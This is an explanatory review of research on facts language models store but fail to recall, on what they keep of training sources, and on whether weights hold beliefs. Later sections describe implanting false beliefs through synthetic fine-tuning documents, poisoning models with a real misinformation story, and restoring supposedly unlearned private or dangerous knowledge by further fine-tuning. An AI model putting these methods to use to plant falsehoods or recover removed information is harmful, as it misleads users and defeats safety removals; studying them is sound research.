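Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from Wikipedia, because developers almost certainly train language models on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected passages and chose an answer in each that a reader couldn't easily guess from the words before it. It then wrote questions for each answer, checked them with Google Search and discarded any with more than one right answer. After a check by hand, 2,150 facts remained.

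One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first test, a model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue the sentence. This passage includes the band's start in Glasgow in 1985 and the names of three founders who came from a band called Friends Again. The second test follows the same passage with a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again, and two ask which band Paterson formed with them.

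Each model answers every question eight times, and passes a question if more than half of the answers that can be marked are right. The model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the passage, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage. Calderon and colleagues ask those four questions with and without thinking, but they never allow thinking in the tests of encoding, because a model might work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

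Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight. Without the passage, it names the bassist six times with one wording of the question and five times with the other. It names the band five times with one wording but only twice with the other. The model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, because it failed one of the four questions. If thinking raises all four scores to five or more, the model recalls the fact only with thinking. If the last score stays at two, the result is a recall failure, even though the model can usually name the bassist.

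The table gives the percentage of facts in each of the five possible profiles for six of the 13 models. The GPT models are OpenAI's, and the others are Google's.

| Model | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled, even with thinking | Not encoded but answered with thinking | Neither encoded nor answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
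| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts but recalled only 72% directly. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66%. These figures are not far from Gemini 3 Pro's, so we can infer little from the size of the gap alone. But in each recall failure, the model usually gives the right answer in one context and fails to do so in another, and a lack of the information can't explain that.

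Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reversed questions, such as the two that ask for Paterson's band, were harder for nearly every model. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts they didn't know without thinking.

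Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly increases what it encodes and doesn't necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But the smallest model had few facts it could fail to recall, because it encoded so few. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from 91% to 41%, so size seems to have helped with recall too.

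The newest models in the study were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and Google and OpenAI have since released others. Recall failures fell from 18.1% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.9% in Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2 had more of them than GPT-5. The rates for current models could therefore be quite a bit higher or lower.

### Why thinking helps

Recalling where Oasis first played doesn't take several steps of reasoning, so it is surprising that thinking helps models answer such questions. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that it gives the right one more often by chance. It might allow the model to infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the answer it has stored.

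Luck is a poor explanation for the gains from thinking in models that developers trained to think. Thinking made consistently right answers more common in these models. More varied guesses might raise the number of right answers out of eight from zero to two, but they wouldn't produce right answers nearly every time. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only prompted to think. Thinking made them more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it consistently, as one would expect if they were just guessing more widely.

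Inference is harder to rule out. A model might write that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and then reasonably guess that Oasis started there. Calderon and colleagues point out that, in the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of those it didn't encode. We would expect this difference if thinking helps with retrieval. They acknowledge that inference could also produce some of it, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may not have stored the related facts needed to infer it.

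They prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation, and it explains some answers much better than inference from related facts does. General information about Glasgow bands might suggest a likely venue, but it wouldn't produce the name Bobby Paterson. For a club, a city or a year, a few related facts could narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess. Retrieval and inference can also work together, since writing down "Manchester" both excludes many venues and gives the model a cue. Someone who had read all the intermediate text would still find it difficult to apply Audi's distinction between retrieving a belief and forming one here.

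### Giving a model the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a model a cue instead of letting it find its own. They placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The idea comes from experiments in which people with a word on the tip of their tongue hear its first sound. A token can be longer than a sound, however, and for the English questions the first token averaged between three and four characters.

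Sok and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered about 12,000 English trivia and search-engine questions. The correct answers were all at least two tokens long, so the cue, which was the first token, was never the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors, and more than 40% for all but the three weakest models. For example, the largest Llama model got 3,058 questions wrong without the cue. The cue corrected 47% of those errors, but it also made 4% of the model's correct answers wrong.

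Much of the difficulty seems to lie at the start of an answer. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered trivia questions, its probabilities were most spread out across tokens at the first step, and this spread predicted errors nearly as well as the average spread over the whole answer. Across all 16 models, the cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but only 30% of those in which it had ranked below a thousand others.

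Several controls show that the content of the cue matters. A random first token reduced accuracy in every model, by 23 percentage points on average. Sok and colleagues also gave two Llama models the most probable first token that didn't begin the right answer. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. Starting the reply with a stock phrase, "Given the question, my answer is", made almost no difference.

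These controls don't show that the models had stored the answers, because the right token also supplies information. In Sok and colleagues' example, someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 40%, Athens 30%, Paris 20%, and cities that don't begin with P the remaining 10%. It would answer London. Given the letter P, the probability of Paris would rise to 100%, even though the model had only a vague sense of which cities host the Olympics. The category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment raised the same problem.

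Sok and colleagues have two reasons for thinking that the cue did more than give the answer away. The first comes from questions for which the right first token wasn't among those the model itself found likely. For these questions, they compared the cue with choosing the best of the answers that the likely tokens led to. If the cue worked by giving the answer away, its advantage should be largest for tokens that begin only one answer in the dataset. The advantage was about 8 points for those tokens, but between 10 and 16 points for tokens shared by two to twenty answers. It nearly disappeared for tokens shared by more than twenty. This makes it less likely that the cue simply identified the answer, though the question may still rule out all but one of the answers that share a token.

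Sok and colleagues also asked each model the same questions 16 times with thinking and no cue. In the smaller of two Llama models, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. In the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat one success in 16 attempts as Calderon and colleagues' sign that a model encodes a fact, but Calderon and colleagues exclude thinking from their test of encoding and require a model to be right more than half the time. One success in 16 could easily be a fresh inference or a lucky guess. The overlap does show that the cue and thinking tend to help with the same questions, but those could be the questions where a partly informed guess is easiest.

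### Right starts and wrong starts

Sok and colleagues designed a better test to separate stored information from the information in the cue. They again used questions for which the right start wasn't among the model's likely first tokens, and paired those that called for the same type of answer. For example, a question about a host city whose answer is Paris might be paired with one whose answer is London. They then tested each question with each of the two first tokens, so every token was the right start for one question and a wrong start for the other. For each question, the model's original probabilities for the two tokens differed by less than a factor of three. If a token merely narrows the range of cities, "P" and "L" should affect the model similarly.

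Either starting token changed the model's answer on most questions, at similar rates. But the four models in this test continued with more confidence after the right start on 60–67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. More confidence means that the model's probabilities for the following tokens were less spread out.

This is good evidence that the weights often held something relevant to the particular question, though it also suggests that they often didn't. Suppose a model always continues the right start more confidently when it has stored the answer and does so half the time otherwise. Preferences of 60–67% would then mean that it had stored the answers to between a fifth and a third of these questions. This estimate is rough because stored information could affect confidence without determining it. A loose association between Paris and the early Olympics might also produce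 the preference in a model that hasn't stored where the 1900 games took place.

A model's confidence was also a poor guide to the right first character. Sok and colleagues had one Llama model begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits in turn, then used the model's own probabilities to choose among the results. At least one of the answers was right for 64% of the questions, but choosing this way raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. When the model had originally begun with the wrong character, it usually continued the right one more confidently than most of the alternatives, but in 60% of these cases it did so no more confidently than it continued its original choice.

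### Answers ranked first but never generated

A model may store an answer that it never produces, however many times it is asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by testing three models on about 1,700 questions about book authors, product makers, record labels and spouses. The models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the right answer to the set if the model hadn't produced it.

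They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. They trained and tested it on different questions, so it couldn't have learned the test answers during training. On average, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the model's output probabilities did. Its relative advantage was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

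In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't generated it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues got 7.2% with a stricter count, which required that no version of the right answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. If the right answers had always been among the candidates, choosing the one the classifier ranked highest would have given an accuracy of 32%. Choosing from the answers the models generated gave 24%, and taking their most probable token at each step gave 21%.

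The classifier's ranking can differ from the model's output. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The classifier still ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers. The model occasionally generated "Volvo", so this isn't one of the extreme cases.

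If a question had produced only ten different wrong answers, a classifier that ranked at random would still put the right one first one time in eleven. A correct ranking is therefore stronger evidence when there are many different wrong answers. The classifier also had to be given the right answer before it could rank it, as Schacter's students had to see a word before they could pick it out. A model could have stored enough to distinguish the right author from the wrong ones without having stored the author's name as an answer to the question. Such a model would have stored less than a person who briefly can't recall a fact, but its weights must still have held some information about the answer for the classifier to detect it.

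### Facts that return after fine-tuning

A cue gives a model part of the answer, and the classifier receives all of it. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing whether a seemingly lost fact returns after further training that doesn't mention it. By using invented facts, they can also ensure that general knowledge wouldn't help.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to answer questions about these people. When they fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

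To find out whether the old facts were gone, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% if they did this just after the collapse, and to 96% if they waited until the model had finished learning about the new people. The retraining used the same kind of question about the same original population, but it couldn't have supplied the missing answers, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. In Groninger and Groninger's experiment on relearning, by contrast, the students saw the forgotten pairs again. Since the model couldn't have scored 96% by guessing or inference, it must have kept nearly all of the facts. Zheng and colleagues think it had lost the ability to apply them to the old task.

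*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) interprets a similar collapse differently. The researchers fine-tuned a model on new invented people and saw its performance on the old ones drop within a few hundred steps. Mixing old examples into the training restored only part of what had been lost. The model's patterns of attention, the process by which it draws information from earlier words such as a person's name, had hardly changed. The researchers therefore concluded that the new facts had corrupted the old ones in the layers that store associations. They supported this by producing similar results in a small network without attention.

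Newer work suggests that this last step doesn't follow. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, trained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in set B. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although set A never reappeared in the training, and later slowly declined again.

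They explain the collapse with a small network that, like Zucchet and colleagues' one, has no attention. Each fact has a key, which stands for the person it is about, and every key combines a part that all facts share with a part of its own. The strength of the shared part is a number α between 0 and 1. When the network trains on new facts, the activations for every old fact change at a rate of roughly

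−α × the average error on the new facts

The old facts therefore all move in the same direction. Suppose the people in set A come from northern towns, while those in set B and all the new people come from southern towns. The network first learns to favour southern towns, so it starts giving southern answers for the people in set A. It still has the information that distinguishes one northerner from another. At the lowest point of the collapse, the right answer for most facts in set A still ranked above every other answer in its own half of the possible answers.

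The recovery depends on normalization, a step in language models that rescales each list of activations to a fixed size. Without it, the old facts in the small network never came back. Because the size is fixed, a large shift shared across facts shrinks the part of the activations that is specific to each fact. This does no harm while the network still gets the new facts wrong. Once the network has learned them individually, the shift starts to hide them too, so training reduces it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end.

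Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in full models. In a model trained on the invented people, subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse. In a language model that had already gone through ordinary training, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. The facts themselves wore away when the new answers overlapped with both old sets. There was then no common shift, and recall of both sets declined steadily. The same drop in accuracy can therefore come from facts that are hidden or facts that are damaged, and stable attention isn't enough to tell which. Even a network without attention can fail to recall facts it still stores.

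### Facts that return after deliberate unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove information from a model, for instance because it is private or dangerous, which they call unlearning. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning can often restore knowledge that a model was supposed to forget. Recovery is strong evidence of storage only if the fine-tuning data excludes the fact itself and anything that would help the model infer it.

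*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines this more closely in networks that learn logical clauses rather than language. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses could bring it back. They propose two explanations. The erasure may have moved the weights only slightly, so almost any further change could restore the clause. Alternatively, the erased clause and the unrelated ones may share some weights, so improving the others also repairs the erased one. The first explanation implies that most of the clause was still there. If the second is right, the new training may have rebuilt part of the clause, so its return would be weaker evidence that the network had kept it.

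## Experiments on what language models keep of the sources they learned from

Sally still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten which newspaper told her so. A language model that has learned a fact may be in a similar position, because training keeps no separate record of where a text came from. The weights might still hold the claim's grounds, such as which document asserted it and what reasons the document gave. They might hold only some information about the source's reliability, so that the model treats the claim as coming from a good or bad source but can't name it. Or they might hold nothing except the claim.

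### Sources with a good record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that was right before. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and gave each person a random string of letters as an alias. They then fine-tuned the open 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The training data also included definitions that linked aliases to names, each beginning with one of two random tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always fitted the answers, such as a definition saying that xyz was Cleopatra. The other marked unreliable definitions, which never fitted them, such as one saying that abc was Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

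Next, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions to show which tag to trust. They then asked about the aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. The model got more answers right when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small, but it was statistically clear across 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags.

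Because the tags were random, the model couldn't have known anything about them beforehand. When each tag was right only half the time in the first round of training, the difference disappeared. The model also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't just memorised one kind better, but it made less use of definitions with the unreliable tag when answering questions. A control in which some of the new definitions had a third tag, one the model had never seen, is harder to explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

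The researchers also checked whether the model kept any trace of the tags. They trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had come with an alias's definition, using the model's activations as it processed a question about that alias. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so in that case the model had kept information about the reliability of individual claims. It failed when the definitions had their usual order of tag, alias, name. The model learned more from the reliable source in both cases, so with the usual order the source's track record affected how well the model learned a claim but apparently left no other trace. A more powerful classifier might have found one, so the failure is only moderate evidence that there was none.

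Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of such an effect with more realistic sources. They fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents supporting a false claim, and rewrote them to vary who made the claim. It made no difference whether the people and institutions were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claim's influence on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. All the documents for a claim agreed with one another, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if a good source contradicted a bad one.

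Models respond to credibility when the prompt names the sources of conflicting claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Because the sources were given in the prompt, the result doesn't show what the models' weights keep of sources from their training.

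Developers can also label sources during pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, by putting a web address or other description before each document. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well as one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same reduction in tokens with other labels, including quality scores, as long as they are fine-grained. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that detailed topic labels worked about as well as web addresses. One explanation it offers is that labels help a model organise what it learns by grouping similar documents, even if the model learns nothing about the quality of each group. These results therefore show that labels are useful in training,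 but not that a model records how reliable the source of each fact was.

### Naming the document

A model that kept the grounds for a fact might be able to name the document it came from. *EconCausal* (2025) tested whether 19 models could identify 68 economics and finance papers from short descriptions of their research questions, without a search engine. Closed models gave the right title, journal and at least one author for 22.7% of the papers on average, and open models for 0.6%. There was no reliable link between naming a paper and correctly answering the question it had studied, so models that named more papers were not necessarily drawing on them to answer. A model that answered correctly may have absorbed the finding but not its source, or worked out the answer from general knowledge of economics.

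In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to cite the documents they trained on. The simplest method adds the title to the end of each document. A more demanding method, which they call active indexing, uses a language model to write extra training examples from the documents. Some examples name a document and ask about its contents, while others give answers that draw on several documents and cite each one. These examples contain about seven times as much text as the original documents. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters.

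| Source of the documents | No training on the documents | Titles added at the end | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Newly invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The Wikipedia figures start high partly because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, which is easy to guess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because Huang and colleagues restricted the other models to a list of possible titles but couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1.

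Adding titles failed mainly because the model didn't connect them with particular facts. When a model trained this way saw the full text of an invented document, it ranked the right title first 27% of the time, and more repetition raised this to 75%. But when it had only a question and its own answer, it found the right title 8% of the time, and more repetition lowered this to 6%. With active indexing, the figures were 95% for full documents and 54% for its own answers. The gap between results for full documents and for answers resembles the gap between encoding a fact and recalling it, except that here the model fails to recall the fact's source.

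A model might also choose a citation by picking the title that sounds most relevant. Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer. The correct title came 208th on average, yet the model got about 40% of its citations right in the groups where similarity was least helpful, so it had evidently learned connections between facts and titles. These connections count as retained grounds in a limited sense, since the model can cite the document where a fact appears. They don't show that its confidence in the fact depends on that document, or that it would give up the fact on learning that the document was unreliable, because the connection could simply be another fact it has learned.

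*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier version of this approach. The researchers gave each document an identifier, trained the model to cite some of the documents, and tested it on others. Huang and colleagues point out that this work used uniform, invented biographies. They found that its method of repeating the identifier after each fact did little for real documents. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to tag whole bodies of training data so that a model's output can identify which one led to an answer. Developers have to add the tags during training, so they can't use the method on an existing model, and it is unclear whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

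An investigator can also look for the source without asking the model. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a program to rank documents by how likely they were to support a model's answer, and tested it with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. It ranked the right article in its top ten 52% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best standard search method. This helps someone who has the documents. But if a librarian finds the article Sally read, that shows where her belief probably came from and doesn't show that she remembers the article.

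### A trace of when a fact arrived

People who forget where they learned something often have a rough idea of when. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found something similar in a small Llama model. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with aliases, divided the people into six groups, and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn. Using the model's activations, a classifier could then distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. The classifier hadn't been trained on the aliases in the test, so it must have detected a general sign of how recently the model had learned about someone.

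The sign persisted after 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, with accuracy still about 63%, where chance would give 50%. In a version with two groups, the researchers trained the model to identify which group an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for aliases left out of this extra training. They don't claim that models use this information without such training.

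The trace was much weaker for individual facts. In another experiment, both groups included the same people but different questions about them. A classifier was right only about 60% of the time about when the model had learned the answer to a particular question, and it lost this ability after mixed training. A date of learning is not a ground for believing a claim or a sign that the claim is reliable, but it could help identify claims from a bad source if the model had learned them all in one batch. It would help little with ordinary training data, which mixes good and bad sources.

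### Conclusions that survive challenge

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model can absorb a claim from entirely false sources. They used language models to write 40,000 documents supporting each of 24 false claims, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one claim at a time, together with the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the claim in the model's prompt and editing its weights directly.

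One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether it affected more than answers to direct questions about baking, the researchers asked for code to control a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Across the 24 claims, models generally gave answers that fitted the false claim if they had learned it from documents or had it in the prompt. Direct editing mostly failed to produce such answers. Training on paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions that depended on the claim indirectly.

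The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models often abandoned claims given in the prompt but kept most of those they had learned from documents. More thinking made little difference. When a Qwen model thought before answering, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

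*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists, to try to make those claims work more like claims learned from documents. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model gave up the claims more easily in a long argument than models trained on documents about a single claim.

To compare implanted claims with ordinary knowledge, Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise true and false statements from a model's activations. It usually classed an implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But it did the same for claims in the prompt, which models readily gave up, so this test can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted.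 They trained a classifier to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Did the stricter classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Plausible event from before then | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five areas |
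| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Usually |
| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Usually |

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that contained it. It could have identified the error without retaining any doubt about the documents, because so much else in its weights conflicts with the law. The classifier's success isn't clear evidence that the model retained a mark of unreliability either. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on words of surprise, which were more common in their documents than in ordinary web pages.

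They also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some models named the subject of the implanted claim, especially if the researchers hadn't taken steps to make it less prominent. But models named it about equally often when told that they had learned something true. The training had made the subject come up more easily without marking the claim as false. For the more plausible claims, these experiments give good evidence that models retained the conclusion, but almost no evidence that they retained information about how bad its source was.

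### Warnings and later corrections

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When asked whether to trust the documents, the model easily recognised them as false, so it could understand the warnings. Yet after training on the documents, it answered as though the plausible claims were true.

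The researchers found that the model retained the conclusion but didn't treat it as unreliable. This resembles forgotten defeat, but they didn't test whether the model could still reproduce the warning, so it may have stored the warning and failed to apply it.

A different kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the model may have copied the claims from the instruction, which included them, instead of storing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning on the documents also summarised the claims and did little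 to stop the model learning them.

The wording of a warning may matter as well. In informal experiments described on the forum LessWrong, a user called gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false. Naming a known fiction writer as the author, or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim, significantly reduced the document's influence. This is possibly because ordinary training data contains many novels and expert rebuttals, but few documents that open with a statement that they are false. If the result holds up, a source can affect what a model concludes when the text presents the source in a familiar way, though this wouldn't show that the model remembers the novelist or the expert afterwards.

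Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied what language models keep of a false story. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts reported arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure as 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

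In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the figure and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers when they gave the true figure of 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged never led to it. The models had therefore learned the story from the wording and didn't need the inflated figure to support it. The figure they lost was a detail and not their grounds for the conclusion, although they appear at first to have forgotten their evidence. The experiment covered only one news story, and the number of false answers varied a good deal between training runs.

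People sometimes learn of a defeater long after forming a belief, and researchers can imitate this by training a model on a falsehood and then on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals in place of the true ones, then trained it on the correct statements. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also had it play a game in which its answers to seven yes-or-no questions determined which of eight cities to pick as a country's capital. It picked the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model given the same corrective training without first learning the false capitals scored 88.4%.

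The game ended with the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so the old falsehoods weren't resurfacing. The model had become bad at answering the yes-or-no questions, even when the true and false capitals called for the same answer. Training on the false statements had clearly changed its weights in a way that damaged this skill, but nothing in its answers pointed to those statements.

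## Which human precedents apply to information in network weights

People and language models both hold information they fail to produce, and both can keep a conclusion without its source. But the arguments about people assume that people have beliefs and evidence, and it isn't obvious that network weights have either.

### Whether weights can hold beliefs

A natural proposal is that a network's weights hold something like dispositional beliefs, and its activations something like occurrent ones. Chalmers (2025) draws the distinction this way in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. His human example of a dispositional belief is his own belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even when asleep.

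Chalmers is interested in attitudes towards propositions, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. He stresses that finding a proposition in a system doesn't reveal which attitude the system has to it. The proposition that a certain group is unsuccessful could be part of the system's model of the world or a goal. Tests of encoding face the same problem. A model that can complete a Wikipedia sentence about Bobby Paterson can presumably also complete a sentence that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but completing it doesn't show whether the model treats the address as real.

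Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also place dispositional representations in the weights, but they discuss a reason to doubt that these are beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong evidence against it, which requires that she can. A model's weights stay fixed during use, so the model seems unable to change what they contain. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to its prompt. For example, it may answer a question about Marie Curie's nationality better if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. But this reply applies only to beliefs in the activations. If Helton is right, the weights hold fixed representations that can guide action and inference but are "not subject to rational obligations".

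Helton's requirement may be too strict. Suppose a patient with amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, is told that his old school has closed. He may accept this for a few minutes and then go back to thinking that it is open. He still seems to believe that it is open, although nothing he hears will change his mind for long. Evidence also doesn't have to be something a person can revise. A driver's experience of seeing a red light is evidence about the light. She may have to revise what she concludes from the experience, but she can't be obliged to revise the experience itself. So even if the weights aren't subject to rational obligations, the information in them could still be evidence for an answer that is.

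Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different doubt. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They argue that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. A model trained only to predict text is more like the person imagining. Its internal states do their job if they help it predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Even an accurate model of the world inside it would be there only to improve its predictions.

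Developers usually train a model further before they release it, often by having people rate its answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that if the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire the aim of being true and so become beliefs. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true. If this account is right, we learn least about belief from the experiments that control most carefully what a network has learned, because they often use small networks that researchers trained on information about invented people.

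### Having evidence without belief

Even if weights hold no beliefs, some of the human cases could still apply to them on some views. On Williamson's view none would, if knowledge requires belief, because a model without beliefs would then know nothing and have no evidence. But Feldman starts from all the information in a person's mind, and Audi describes a person who sees a bird fly past and stores something about its colour before she believes anything about it.

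Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model but misleading to speak of its beliefs. He thinks the word "belief" applies primarily to creatures that act and find things out. A simple chatbot can't go and look when someone asks whether a pot across the room is full of water. He thinks the word can be used with less caution as developers add cameras, web access or a robot body. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

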